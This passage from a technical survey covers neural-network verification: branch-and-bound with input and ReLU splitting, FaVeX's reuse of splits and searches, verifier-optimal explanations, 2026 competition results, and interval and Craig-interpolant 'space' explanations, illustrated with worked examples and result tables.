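Slicing fixes its cuts before it is known which checks are hard, whereas a branch-and-bound verifier cuts a problem only where its bounds have failed to settle it. The verifier continues until it reaches an answer or runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 competition all use branch-and-bound with linear bounds computed on a graphics processor.

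The verifier keeps a list of unresolved subproblems. At the start, the list contains only the original check. The verifier then repeats four steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and search it for a counterexample. If the search finds one, stop, because the fixed features are not sufficient.
2. Compute a lower bound on the lead, which is the predicted class's score minus the highest other score.
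3. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem, since it can't contain a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the subproblem in two and add both parts to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the verifier has proved every part, so the fixed features are sufficient. If time runs out first, the check remains undecided.

Suppose that, in the example network, x2 is fixed at 0.2 and x1 can vary over [0, 0.7]. Suppose also that the counterexample search tries only the midpoint of each range, and that the verifier bounds the lead, A − B = 2·h2, directly.

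| Range of x1 | Midpoint | A − B at the midpoint | Lower bound on A − B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0 | split |
| 0.35 to 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.65 | 0.3 | proved |
| 0 to 0.35 | 0.175 | 0 | not needed | counterexample |

The tie at x1 = 0.175 ends the search, so x1 has to stay in the explanation. Bounding the difference between the scores matters here because interval arithmetic on the separate scores would leave the upper half unresolved too, with A at 0.7 or more and B at 0.75 or less.

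### Cutting only where the bounds fail

A harder check shows the advantage over cuts fixed in advance. Suppose the observed x1 is 0.51 and the program frees x2 over [0.2, 0.5]. A always wins, but at x2 = 0.5 its lead is only 0.02. With interval arithmetic on the separate scores, the verifier makes four cuts:

- It cuts the whole range at 0.35 and proves the lower half.
- It cuts the upper half at 0.425 and proves the part below.
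- It cuts the remainder at 0.4625, and again proves the part below.
- It cuts the last piece at 0.48125 and proves both parts.

The result is five parts, which become narrower towards x2 = 0.5, where the lead is smallest. Equal parts as narrow as the last one would require 16 separate proofs. If x1 were 0.7 instead, linear bounds would prove the same check without any cuts, but slicing would still make its cuts.

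Competition results give some idea of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in 2026, runs an attack, computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and then stops without splitting. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which uses similar bounds and then splits, proved 139. But on a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, so splitting was hardly needed there.

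A MILP solver also works by branch and bound, but it solves a linear program for every subproblem. Linear bounds are looser than those from a linear program but much faster to compute. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, processes up to 2,000 subproblems at once. It passes a subproblem to a MILP solver only when few or no unstable neurons remain.

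### Splitting input ranges or ReLU signs

The example above splits the range of an input feature. A verifier can instead choose an unstable neuron and split on the sign of its sum z. One subproblem adds the condition z ≥ 0 and the other adds z < 0, so the neuron is linear in both and needs no approximation.

With x2 fixed at 0.2, splitting on h2 gives:

- Inactive: x1 is below 0.2, and A − B is 0 everywhere.
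- Active: x1 is at least 0.2, and A − B equals 2·(x1 − 0.2), which is 0 at x1 = 0.2.

Both parts contain a tie, so the verifier can stop as soon as it has examined one of them.

An ordinary linear bound can't make full use of the new condition, because it takes its minimum over the whole box. In the active case it would still consider x1 = 0 and give −0.4 as the lower bound on A − B. β-CROWN, the extension that gives α,β-CROWN half its name, corrects this by subtracting a multiple of z:

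A − B ≥ (A − B) − β·z, for any β ≥ 0, because z ≥ 0 in this subproblem.

Here A − B = 2·z, so β = 2 makes the right-hand side zero for every x1. The lower bound rises from −0.4 to 0, which is the true minimum. In a larger network, the verifier adjusts one β for every split neuron.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Each cut narrows the intervals throughout the network, and halving all five features of an ACAS Xu network once produces only 32 boxes. On images, input splitting has the same problem as slicing, because cutting one pixel barely narrows the intervals and cutting them all produces far too many boxes. Splitting on a ReLU works better on images because it removes that neuron's approximation error however many pixels feed into it.

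ReLU splitting must also end, because the number of sign combinations is finite. Input splitting has no fixed limit on the number of splits, because a smaller lead requires narrower boxes, as in the check with x1 at 0.51.

The tools mostly follow this division. PyRAT, which placed third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on large ReLU networks. CORA splits both at the same time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban use only ReLU splitting because their experiments are on images.

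### Reusing splits from the previous check

Computing an explanation requires hundreds of checks on the same network, and consecutive checks often differ by one freed feature. A verifier that starts each check from scratch may make nearly the same splits every time. FaVeX, a method by De Palma and colleagues, avoids some of this repetition by storing the final subproblems of one check and starting the next check from them.

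The paper's example is a network with nine features, trained on breast cancer data. The verifier tests feature x8 with x1 to x5 already free. It splits on the sign of one neuron, then splits the negative side on a second neuron, and ends with three subproblems. When it tests x9 next, it starts from those three subproblems.

Reusing splits is safe even though the second check covers a larger domain, because the three sets of sign conditions cover every possible input and the verifier computes new bounds for each. It does not reuse the earlier proofs.

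The stored subproblems must leave no gap, though, and the published pseudocode leaves one when a check times out. It saves the subproblems still on the list but not the one the verifier was working on, so a later check that starts from the saved subproblems could miss a counterexample. The program described in the paper avoids this by never reusing subproblems from a check that timed out.

On a fully connected network with 100 ReLUs, reusing stored splits made computing explanations about 1.7 times faster for traffic signs and 1.8 times faster for CIFAR-10. On convolutional networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs, it changed the running time by less than 2%, sometimes increasing it. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the large number of neurons to choose from, which makes a split that helped one check unlikely to help the next.

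Storing too many subproblems can also slow the search. On MNIST, FaVeX took 613 seconds per explanation for the smaller convolutional network when storing at most 25 subproblems, and 786 seconds with no limit.

### Reusing learned conflicts

Elsaleh and colleagues (March 2026) reuse results rather than splits. They call an impossible combination of neuron signs a conflict. For instance, if x1 ranges over [0.6, 0.7] and x2 over [0.2, 0.5], x1 − x2 is always positive, so no counterexample can have h2 inactive.

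The verifier passes its conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a true-or-false formula can be satisfied. At each subproblem, the SAT solver checks the signs chosen so far against these conflicts. If it finds a contradiction, the verifier drops the subproblem. Otherwise, the solver may deduce the signs of further neurons.

The conflict may not hold in a larger domain, because h2 can be inactive if x1 can fall to 0. When a program searches for the largest ε at which an input is robust, conflicts found at a large ε also hold at every smaller ε. On MNIST, reusing them cut the average time for this search from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of inputs solved within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

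Computing explanations offers fewer opportunities to reuse conflicts. If a batch of features fails its check, the program then frees only part of the batch, so the domain shrinks and the conflicts still hold. After a successful check, the domain grows and the conflicts may no longer hold. For the traffic-sign images where reuse was possible, the verifier stored an average of 92 conflicts per image, but they helped only 2.3 times per image. This is consistent with the tiny reduction in explanation size.

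Stored splits therefore suit the deletion algorithm better, because they remain usable when the domain grows.

### Where FaVeX saves most of its time

A feature stays in an explanation when the verifier finds a counterexample, so finding counterexamples quickly matters as much as proving bounds. FaVeX reuses the most promising point from the previous search, even if that point was not a counterexample. It keeps the earlier features at their values there and changes only the newly freed one.

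In the example network at ε = 0.3, with x2 already free, the previous search would have ended at x2 = 0.5, where A's lead has fallen from 1.0 to 0.4. When the program frees x1, it leaves x2 at 0.5 and lowers x1 from 0.7 towards 0.4, where the classes tie. The search therefore has one dimension instead of two. Even for an image with hundreds of freed pixels, the search has only one dimension if the pixel being freed is treated as a single number.

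If a quick ordinary attack fails, FaVeX runs this restricted search from 128 starting points at once. If that also fails, branch and bound continues as usual, so the shortcut can't produce a false proof.

The third part of FaVeX is its switch from batches to single features. The table shows the average time per explanation on the network with 100 ReLUs as each part is added. All methods use the same verifier.

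| Method | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one feature at a time | 243 s | 688 s | 468 s |
| binary search | 146 s | 477 s | 198 s |
| + stored splits | not used | 275 s | 111 s |
| + restricted search | 58 s | 55 s | 25 s |
| + switch to single features (FaVeX) | 48 s | 30 s | 14 s |

The largest speed-up over binary search is 16 times on GTSRB, and the restricted search contributes the most to it. On MNIST, the verifier calls a MILP solver before making any splits of its own, so it has none to store. The explanations are practically the same size in every row.

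FaVeX also orders the features by a bound on the predicted class's lead, where VeriX+ uses its score. The average explanation sizes on the same network don't show a clear winner:

| Traversal order | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 94 pixels | 852 | 311 |
| VeriX+ | 77 | 290 | 223 |
| FaVeX with interval bounds | 83 | 287 | 221 |
| FaVeX with α-CROWN bounds | 102 | 287 | 204 |

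The tighter α-CROWN bounds give the smallest explanations on CIFAR-10 but the largest on MNIST. This may be because each bound in the ranking applies to one feature varying alone, while the size of the explanation depends on how many features can vary together.

### An explanation with undecided features

On large networks, many checks end without an answer. The deletion algorithm then keeps the feature, so an explanation can mix features that matter with features the verifier couldn't settle. De Palma and colleagues propose to separate them. Their verifier-optimal explanation sorts the features into three groups:

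- Proved irrelevant: the verifier has proved that these features can all vary together without changing the prediction.
- Undecided: the verifier could neither prove that these features can vary as well nor find a counterexample.
- Shown to matter by a counterexample: the verifier finds one when it frees this feature together with all the proved and undecided ones.

The explanation consists of the second and third groups. Fixing the features in both guarantees the prediction, as with an ordinary sufficient set. If the verifier decides every check, the undecided group is empty and the result is an ordinary distance-restricted explanation.

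The algorithm differs from the usual one in a single respect. After an undecided check, it leaves the feature free in later checks instead of fixing it again. The network with nine features gives these results at ε = 0.6:

| Feature | Usual algorithm | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to x5 | freed | proved irrelevant |
| x6 | kept, counterexample | counterexample |
| x7 | kept, time ran out | undecided |
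| x8 | freed | counterexample |
| x9 | kept, time ran out | counterexample |

Because x7 stays free, the later checks cover a larger domain, and the verifier finds a counterexample for x9, where it previously timed out. It also finds one for x8, which the usual algorithm had freed. The new explanation has four features instead of three.

This example doesn't quite satisfy the paper's definition, which requires that adding any single feature to the group gives one the verifier can't prove. The usual algorithm had already proved that x8 can vary along with x1 to x5. FaVeX doesn't find this because, once x7 is undecided, it also frees x7 whenever it tests a later feature. The theorem that FaVeX always meets the definition therefore fails on the paper's own example. The explanation is still sufficient, and retesting the kept features with only the proved ones free could remove x8 from it.

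### Results on a network with 230,000 ReLUs

The largest network in the experiments, CNN-7, has seven layers, 17 million parameters and about 230,000 ReLUs. CNN-7 and the smaller CNN-3 were both trained to make robustness easier to prove. The verifier had 60 seconds for each single-feature check. FaVeX computed both kinds of explanation.

| Network and dataset | ε | Usual definition: pixels kept | Counterexamples | Time | New definition: pixels kept | Counterexamples | Time |
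|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 0.25 | 248 | 0 | 2,690 s | 255 | 160 | 613 s |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 0 | 8,984 s | 462 | 210 | 1,151 s |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 0.25 | 452 | 0 | 14,318 s | 457 | 207 | 4,447 s |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 0 | 25,487 s | 733 | 467 | 6,533 s |

For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, computing an explanation under the usual definition took about seven hours per image and produced no counterexamples. All 731 pixels in the explanation were there only because the verifier had failed to decide their checks. Under the new definition, the computation took less than two hours and produced counterexamples for 467 pixels.

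Leaving undecided pixels free reduces the running time because more of the image can change, which makes counterexamples easier to find. A check ends as soon as the verifier finds a counterexample, while an undecided check can run until its time limit.

Most of this gain comes from the definition rather than from the rest of FaVeX. Under the new definition, testing the pixels one at a time took 6,869 seconds on CIFAR-10, only 5% longer than FaVeX. But on MNIST it took 7,980 seconds, compared with 4,447 for FaVeX.

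The CNN-7 figures are averages over only three images. The CIFAR-10 radius is also eight times the 2/255 the network was trained for, so many counterexamples are to be expected. Even so, the explanation still contains 72% of the image. De Palma and colleagues argue that the pixels with counterexamples are the informative part. They show an MNIST digit where these pixels suggest a recognisable change into another digit, but they didn't test the claim with users.

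### Does the explanation describe the network or the verifier?

A verifier-optimal explanation depends on the software and the time limit. A faster computer could move a pixel out of the undecided group without any change to the network.

Any explanation computed with a time limit has this dependence, but the usual definition hides it by giving every kept feature the same status. A user who sees the 731 pixels for CIFAR-10 can't tell that none of them has been shown to matter. The new definition at least makes this explicit.

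The proofs and counterexamples also hold regardless of who computed them. If the verifier is sound, the proved features can vary without changing the prediction, and anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

The division into groups is much less stable. For CNN-7 on MNIST, with the same three images, ε and time limit, the number of pixels with counterexamples changed as follows:

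| Setting | Pixels with counterexamples |
|---|---|
| one pixel at a time | 142 |
| binary search | 148 |
| FaVeX, at most 25 stored subproblems | 207 |
| FaVeX, at most 500 stored subproblems | 186 |

Changing the limit on stored subproblems moved about 20 pixels between groups, even though this limit does not affect the network's behaviour. The traversal order has a larger effect. On CIFAR-10, the order from VeriX gave an explanation of 945 pixels, 729 of them with counterexamples, compared with 467 of 733 for another order.

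In an ordinary explanation, a counterexample shows that the newly tested feature has to stay, because the features freed earlier have been proved harmless together. A counterexample also shows less under the new definition, because the undecided features vary too and might change the prediction on their own. In the small example, feature x8 has a counterexample even though the verifier had proved that it can vary safely with x1 to x5.

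The objection therefore weakens the ranking but not the guarantee. For the features with counterexamples, the verifier has found a specific change to the input that alters the prediction. De Palma and colleagues call these features "more important" than the undecided ones, but the evidence does not show that. Comparing two such explanations makes sense only if both were computed with the same verifier, time limit, hardware and traversal order.

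### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Better verifiers would leave fewer features undecided without any new definition. The competition results are the clearest evidence of what verifiers can do. The table lists the best result of any tool on each of five benchmarks from 2026, excluding one doubtful result on the transformers.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
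| small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for VGG-16, the largest network, but some of those instances allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are much smaller, but their operations are harder to bound than a ReLU. The transformer and residual-network benchmarks also exclude instances that simple linear bounds can prove, so the share of instances solved would be higher on unselected images.

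The doubtful result comes from the tool ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. No other tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the next-best tool proved only 123, and ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so this result needs independent confirmation.

The benchmark of classifiers trained for provable robustness uses CNN-7 networks and wider versions of them. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of its 60 instances, and no other tool solved more than 33. The selection is deliberately hard, since α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve 18 of the 60 within 1,000 seconds. On all 10,000 test images at ε = 2/255, α,β-CROWN left 6.6% undecided for the standard CNN-7 and 14.3% for the wider version.

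The field is moving quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools, and a year later there were thirteen. It also describes a new technique in α,β-CROWN that discards parts of subproblems already known to contain no counterexample. The tool's developers say the technique cut running time by more than half on a set of control problems. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It solved 3,108 instances with no incorrect results, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164.

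Each competition instance is a single check, but an explanation needs many. VGG-16 takes images with 50,176 pixels, so testing the pixels one at a time would take about 14 hours even if every check finished in one second. Testing the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-100 image could take 28 hours if each check used the full 100 seconds allowed per instance, and some checks would still be undecided.

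## Explanations as regions of the input space

An abductive explanation fixes features at exact values, which is a problem when inputs are real numbers. In the example network, the explanation {x1} guarantees class A for every input with x1 = 0.7. Those inputs form a line segment with zero area along the edge of the domain. The network also predicts class A at x1 = 0.69 for every x2, but the explanation doesn't cover those inputs.

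An explanation that fixes even one feature covers a region of zero volume, however many other features the program has freed. If incomes were continuous, the probability that a second applicant earns exactly as much as the first would be zero. Recorded data is rounded, so two applicants can share an age in years, but exact matches on several features are rare.

Two other explanations of the same prediction are "x1 is above 0.5" and "x1 is larger than x2". Each guarantees class A and covers a region with positive area.

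### Widening each value to an interval

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, start from an abductive explanation S and replace each condition xᵢ = vᵢ with xᵢ ∈ Eᵢ, where Eᵢ is a set that contains vᵢ. The guarantee becomes:

for every x in D: if xᵢ is in Eᵢ for every feature i in S, then the classifier predicts c at x.

Each Eᵢ must also be as large as possible, meaning that adding any other value to it would break the guarantee. For real-valued features, the algorithm considers only intervals, and the result is often called an interval explanation.

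One example is a classifier of student grades. The final score is the higher of two marks, a weighted average of quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%), and the mark for an optional project. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B. One abductive explanation for this grade is "quiz = 5, project = 8". Widening these values to intervals gives "quiz from 0 to 6.6, project from 7 to 8.8", which applies to many more students.

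The procedure widens the interval for one feature at a time. It raises the upper end in small steps and checks after each step whether the guarantee still holds. When a check fails, it undoes the last step, then lowers the lower end in the same way.

The step size affects how far the interval grows and how many checks this takes. In the example network, a step of 0.01 lowers the lower end of x1 from 0.7 to 0.51 in 19 successful checks, and the twentieth fails because of the tie at 0.5. With a step of 0.2, the first check is already at 0.5 and fails, so the interval never grows. Izza and colleagues suggest binary search as a faster alternative.

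*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) presents Onestep, a method that avoids steps by using a MILP solver to find the nearest value at which a counterexample exists. For x1, the solver finds that 0.5 is the largest value up to 0.7 that allows a tie for some x2. The interval therefore starts just above 0.5, and finding this bound takes one optimisation instead of a series of checks. With x2 free, the explanation now covers a rectangle with an area of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

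### The order of widening

The first intervals to grow can leave no room for the others. Izza and colleagues mention a variant that starts with every feature fixed, and in the example network its result depends entirely on the order:

- If x2 goes first, it can take its full range, because x1 is still 0.7. Then x1 can fall to just above 0.5, and the area is 0.06.
- If x1 goes first, it can fall to just above 0.2, because x2 is still 0.2. Then x2 can't rise at all, and the region is a line again.

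Izza and colleagues state that the features whose intervals stay restricted in this variant form an abductive explanation. The second order is an exception because both features stay restricted even though {x1} alone is sufficient.

Rocha Filho and colleagues address the problem with a second method, Twostep, which grows each interval part of the way in a first pass and as far as it still can in a second. Suppose the first pass goes halfway and x1 again grows before x2. The lower end of x1 could fall to 0.2 but stops at 0.45. The upper end of x2 could then rise to 0.45 but stops at 0.325. In the second pass, x1 falls to just above 0.325, which leaves x2 no room to grow. The resulting area is 0.047, compared with zero for Onestep in the same order.

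Rocha Filho and colleagues tested Onestep and Twostep on 12 datasets, with linear classifiers and ReLU networks. Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.6% more inputs than Onestep's, but took 55.65% more computing time.

Neither method looks for the largest possible region. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) look for it in models made of many decision trees. They extend the hitting-set search for smallest explanations from features to intervals. Suppose a classifier reports a high risk of disease for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kg. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, the prediction can change if the age falls below 60 or the weight falls below 80 kg. The most general explanation therefore covers all ages of at least 60 and all weights of at least 80 kg.

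The search works because a decision tree compares each feature with finitely many thresholds, which leaves finitely many intervals to consider. A ReLU network doesn't give a finite set of intervals like this, because its boundaries can run diagonally.

Their definition also requires the widened features to form an abductive explanation. In the example network, this makes "x1 above 0.5" the most general choice, but the box with x1 above 0.45 and x2 up to 0.45 has a slightly larger area, 0.0625. No box inside A's region is larger, and this one still leaves out about 40% of the region.

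### Space explanations

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, drop the restriction to boxes. A space explanation of class c is any formula φ over the features such that:

for every x in D: if φ(x) is true, then the network predicts c at x.

Abductive and interval explanations are special cases in which φ constrains each feature separately. A general formula can also relate features to each other, as in "x1 > x2".

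| Explanation of the input (0.7, 0.2) | Region covered | Area | Share of A's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0.7 | line segment | 0 | 0% |
| x1 > 0.5 | rectangle | 0.06 | 57% |
| x1 > x2 | everything A wins | 0.105 | 100% |

The definition allows a formula that no input satisfies, so a later paper by the same group requires that at least one input satisfy it. The definition also allows a formula that restates the whole network, which covers the class perfectly but explains nothing. The quality of a space explanation therefore depends on how a program finds the formula.

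### Craig interpolation

Labbaf and colleagues extract the formula from a proof, using a result that the logician William Craig published in 1957. Take two statements P and Q that contradict each other. A Craig interpolant is a formula I with three properties:

- P implies I.
- I and Q contradict each other.
- I mentions only variables that occur in both P and Q.

For explanations, P states the observed input, x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2. Q contains the domain, the network and the negated prediction, encoded as for a sufficiency check. P and Q contradict each other because the network predicts A at this input. The first property means that I covers the observed input. The second means that no counterexample satisfies I, so every input in the domain that satisfies I is classified as A. The third means that I mentions only the features, because the hidden neurons and scores occur only in Q. Every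 such interpolant is therefore a space explanation.

To find one, the program looks at how the solver proved the contradiction. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them up to get an absurdity. In the example:

- P contributes x1 ≥ 0.7 and x2 ≤ 0.2, which add up to x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5.
- Q contributes h2 ≥ x1 − x2, from the ReLU, and h2 ≤ 0, from the negated prediction. Together they give x1 − x2 ≤ 0.

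The contradiction is 0.5 ≤ 0. One interpolant is the sum from P, x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5. Another is the negation of the inequality from Q, x1 − x2 > 0. Both are correct, but x1 − x2 never exceeds 0.5 within the domain, so the first covers only the observed input, while the second covers all of A's region.

Labbaf and colleagues compare five interpolation algorithms, named from "stronger" to "weaker". In logic, a weaker formula is true for more inputs. "Strong" returns the sum of P's inequalities, and "weak" returns the negation of the sum of Q's. "Mid" uses a threshold between these two. In the example, the halfway threshold would give x1 − x2 ≥ 0.25, with an area of 0.031. "Stronger" keeps P's inequalities separate, which in the example only restates the input. It also left every feature at its original value in the experiments. When ReLUs split the proof into several cases, another algorithm joins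 the resulting inequalities with "and" or "or".

The result also depends on which proof the solver finds, and the user doesn't control this. Q contains the bound x2 ≤ 0.5 as well, and a proof that uses this bound derives x1 ≤ 0.5 from Q. The "weak" algorithm then returns x1 > 0.5, the same rectangle as before.

This needs a single solver call. Since P fixes every feature, the solver's proof only has to cover one point, and the interpolant generalises that proof to a region.

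#### Shortening the formula

An interpolant often contains inequalities that the guarantee doesn't need. If its inequalities are all joined by "and", a solver can look for an unsatisfiable core, a subset of them that still contradicts Q. Dropping the rest makes the formula shorter and the region at least as large.

A quick method uses the core taken directly from the solver's proof. An exhaustive method keeps removing conditions until it can't remove any more, which takes many more solver calls. Exhaustive minimisation of the observed input reduces "x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2" to "x1 = 0.7". An abductive explanation is an irreducible core of this kind.

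### The heart-attack experiment

Labbaf and colleagues compared the three kinds of explanation on a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 medical features. The dataset contains 303 patients. The interpolants come from the "weak" algorithm.

| Explanation | Features no longer fixed at one value | Terms in the formula | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
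| abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| interpolant | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

The interpolants were the fastest to compute and allowed every feature to vary within some range. The interval explanations kept an average of nearly three features fixed at a single value, so at least some of those boxes had zero volume. This happened partly because the implementation strictly limited the number of attempts to widen each interval.

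The drawback of the interpolants is that they are longer than interval explanations. Counting terms understates the difference, because a term in an interval explanation concerns one feature, while a term in an interpolant can be an inequality with a coefficient for each of the 13 features. That allows up to 663 coefficients, almost as many as the network's roughly 700 weights.

Judging by the number of terms, these formulas seem to contain one inequality per hidden neuron, keeping it active or inactive as at the observed input, and one per rival class. The paper reports 51 terms for this network, which has 50 hidden neurons and one rival class. It reports about 46 for a network with 40 hidden neurons and six rival classes, and 209 for an MNIST network with 200 neurons and nine rival classes. If the formulas do have this form, the interpolant describes the part of A's region where the network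 computes the same linear function as at the observed input. For the example network, the three inequalities would be x1 + x2 > 0 and two copies of x1 − x2 > 0, so a core needs only one of them.

Minimisation made the formulas readable only on the smallest network, the heart-attack one. Exhaustive minimisation shortened its formulas from 51 terms to 6.4 on average, but the time rose from 0.04 to 7.95 seconds. Starting from the "strong" interpolants, it reached 3.8 terms in 16.8 seconds. On both larger networks it exceeded the limit of two hours for 50 inputs. On MNIST the quick method also ran out of time, except on the formulas from the "stronger" algorithm, which it couldn't shorten.

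Labbaf and colleagues also compared the running time of interpolation with that of VeriX, which tests one pixel at a time. As they enlarged MNIST images from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, the time for VeriX rose steeply, while the time for interpolation stayed relatively stable. When they added hidden layers, interpolation slowed down more than VeriX did. They attribute this to their general-purpose solver, which has no optimisations for neural networks.

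### Comparing regions with each other

One region is clearly better than another if it contains the other. A solver can test this by checking whether one region's formula implies the other's, but often neither does. In the example network, compare the rectangle x1 > 0.5 with the "mid" region x1 − x2 ≥ 0.25. The input (0.55, 0.45) is only in the rectangle, and (0.47, 0.21) is only in the "mid" region. Labbaf and colleagues consistently found that neither interval explanations nor interpolants contained the other on the heart-attack network, so the interpolants let every feature vary somewhat but didn't cover every input the intervals covered.

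Using the box of an interval explanation as P ensures, by the first property of interpolants, that the new region contains the whole box. On the heart-attack network this produced strictly larger regions, but the formulas grew to 63.5 terms and the time increased to 2.53 seconds.

#### Why pictures can exaggerate

A region in 13 dimensions is impossible to draw, so the published plots show two features at a time. There are two ways to reduce the rest:

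- A projection shows every pair of values that the explanation allows for at least one choice of the other features.
- A slice shows the pairs it allows when the other features keep their observed values.

A projection can look much larger than the region where the guarantee holds. Projecting the region x1 > x2 onto x1 covers everything above 0.2, or 71% of x1's range, although the region fills only half of the domain. At x1 = 0.3 the guarantee holds only if x2 is below 0.3, which the projection doesn't show. On the heart-attack network, the projections of the "weaker" interpolants always filled the whole plot, even though none of these interpolants covered the whole domain. A slice is exact for the observed patient's values of the hidden features but gives no information about other values. For boxes, the projection and the slice are identical, so comparing projections makes interpolants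 look larger than they are relative to interval explanations.

Labbaf and colleagues can also compute an interpolant for two chosen features while the others stay fixed. These formulas are easier to shorten and to plot against the network's true decision boundary, and they followed it closely in the published examples. One plot shows risk rising as age increases and blood pressure decreases. Labbaf and colleagues describe this as resembling real-world phenomena, but doctors usually regard high blood pressure as the risk factor, so the plot may have exposed a questionable pattern in the network. Because eleven features are fixed, however, the region again has zero volume in the full domain.

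### Using the activations at the observed input

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) address interpolation's poor scaling to deeper networks in a follow-up, *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. Running the network once shows which neurons are active at the observed input, but the earlier method didn't give the solver this information.

The new method can use a neuron's observed state in two ways. It can guide the neuron, which means the solver tries the observed state first and the other state only if necessary. This affects the search but not the correctness of the result. It can also fix the neuron, which removes the other state from the encoding. The solver then analyzes a simpler network that matches the original only where the neuron keeps its observed state. The program adds that condition to the explanation to keep the guarantee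 valid.

In the example network, h2 is active at (0.7, 0.2). Fixing it as active replaces the ReLU with h2 = x1 − x2 and adds the condition x1 − x2 > 0. This condition excludes no points where the network predicts A, because h2 is active at all of them. In general, though, each fixed neuron can exclude part of the region where the prediction holds. The added conditions are usually diagonal, so an explanation made of intervals can't express them.

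To decide which neurons to fix, the program runs an adversarial attack to find a nearby input that the network classifies differently. Neurons that change state between the two inputs probably matter for the decision, so the program leaves them unfixed and fixes the others.

Kolárik and colleagues trained fully connected networks with up to 14 layers and report explaining deep networks that earlier logic-based methods couldn't handle. Guidance alone made the solver orders of magnitude faster. They compare their method with VeriX but not with its faster successors. They acknowledge that the explanations are still large and complex.

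#### Describing every linear piece

Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function. In *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, Dethise and Canini use this to describe a whole region of inputs instead of one prediction. A MILP solver finds a possible combination of active and inactive neurons, the program excludes it, and the solver looks for another until none remain. Each combination gives a linear function and the region where it is valid.

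The example network has two pieces. A's lead is 2·x1 − 2·x2 where x1 > x2, and zero elsewhere. Dethise and Canini rank the features by multiplying each coefficient by the width of the feature's range, which gives 1.4 for x1 and −0.6 for x2 in the first piece. The method scores features, as LIME and similar methods do, but it also gives the exact region where the scores apply, which LIME doesn't. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and Dethise and Canini acknowledge that the method doesn't scale to large models such as image classifiers.

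### Coverage against readability

Volume is the obvious measure of how much a region covers, but as features are added, volumes shrink quickly and the ratios between them can become very large. A box that keeps 80% of every feature's range covers 5.5% of a domain with 13 features, and about 10^−76 of one with 784 pixels. For random forests trained on a sonar dataset, Izza and colleagues report that widening the ranges multiplied coverage by 3 × 10^35. The explanations had 36 features on average, so this corresponds to widening each range roughly tenfold.

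Measuring an explanation by its volume also gives impossible inputs the same weight as real ones. Rocha Filho and colleagues therefore count how many dataset inputs an explanation covers, which is closer to what a user cares about. They add synthetic inputs because a real dataset may contain too few examples near the one being explained.

Better coverage only helps if someone can use the region. A bank could tell an applicant that the decision would be the same for any income above 4,000, and the applicant could check whether a planned job change matters. An applicant couldn't do this with 51 inequalities over 13 features. The inequalities don't save much work in classifying a second applicant either, since checking them takes about as much arithmetic as running the network. A long formula is still useful to a program that needs a guarantee for a whole region, for instance to allow for measurement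 errors in several features at once.

For images, covering more of the input space can even make an explanation harder to read. In the survey by Kolárik and colleagues, the "weak" interpolants for handwritten digits cover more than the "strong" ones, but the pictures summarising their regions are fuzzier, and Kolárik and colleagues recommend the stronger algorithms for images. Labbaf and colleagues call their explanations "more meaningful" than earlier ones, but they support this with coverage, formula sizes and plots, and did not test the explanations on users. For tabular data, intervals are the safer choice when a person has to read the result, since on the heart-attack network they added little more than one term to the abductive explanation and freed twice as many features from their exact values.
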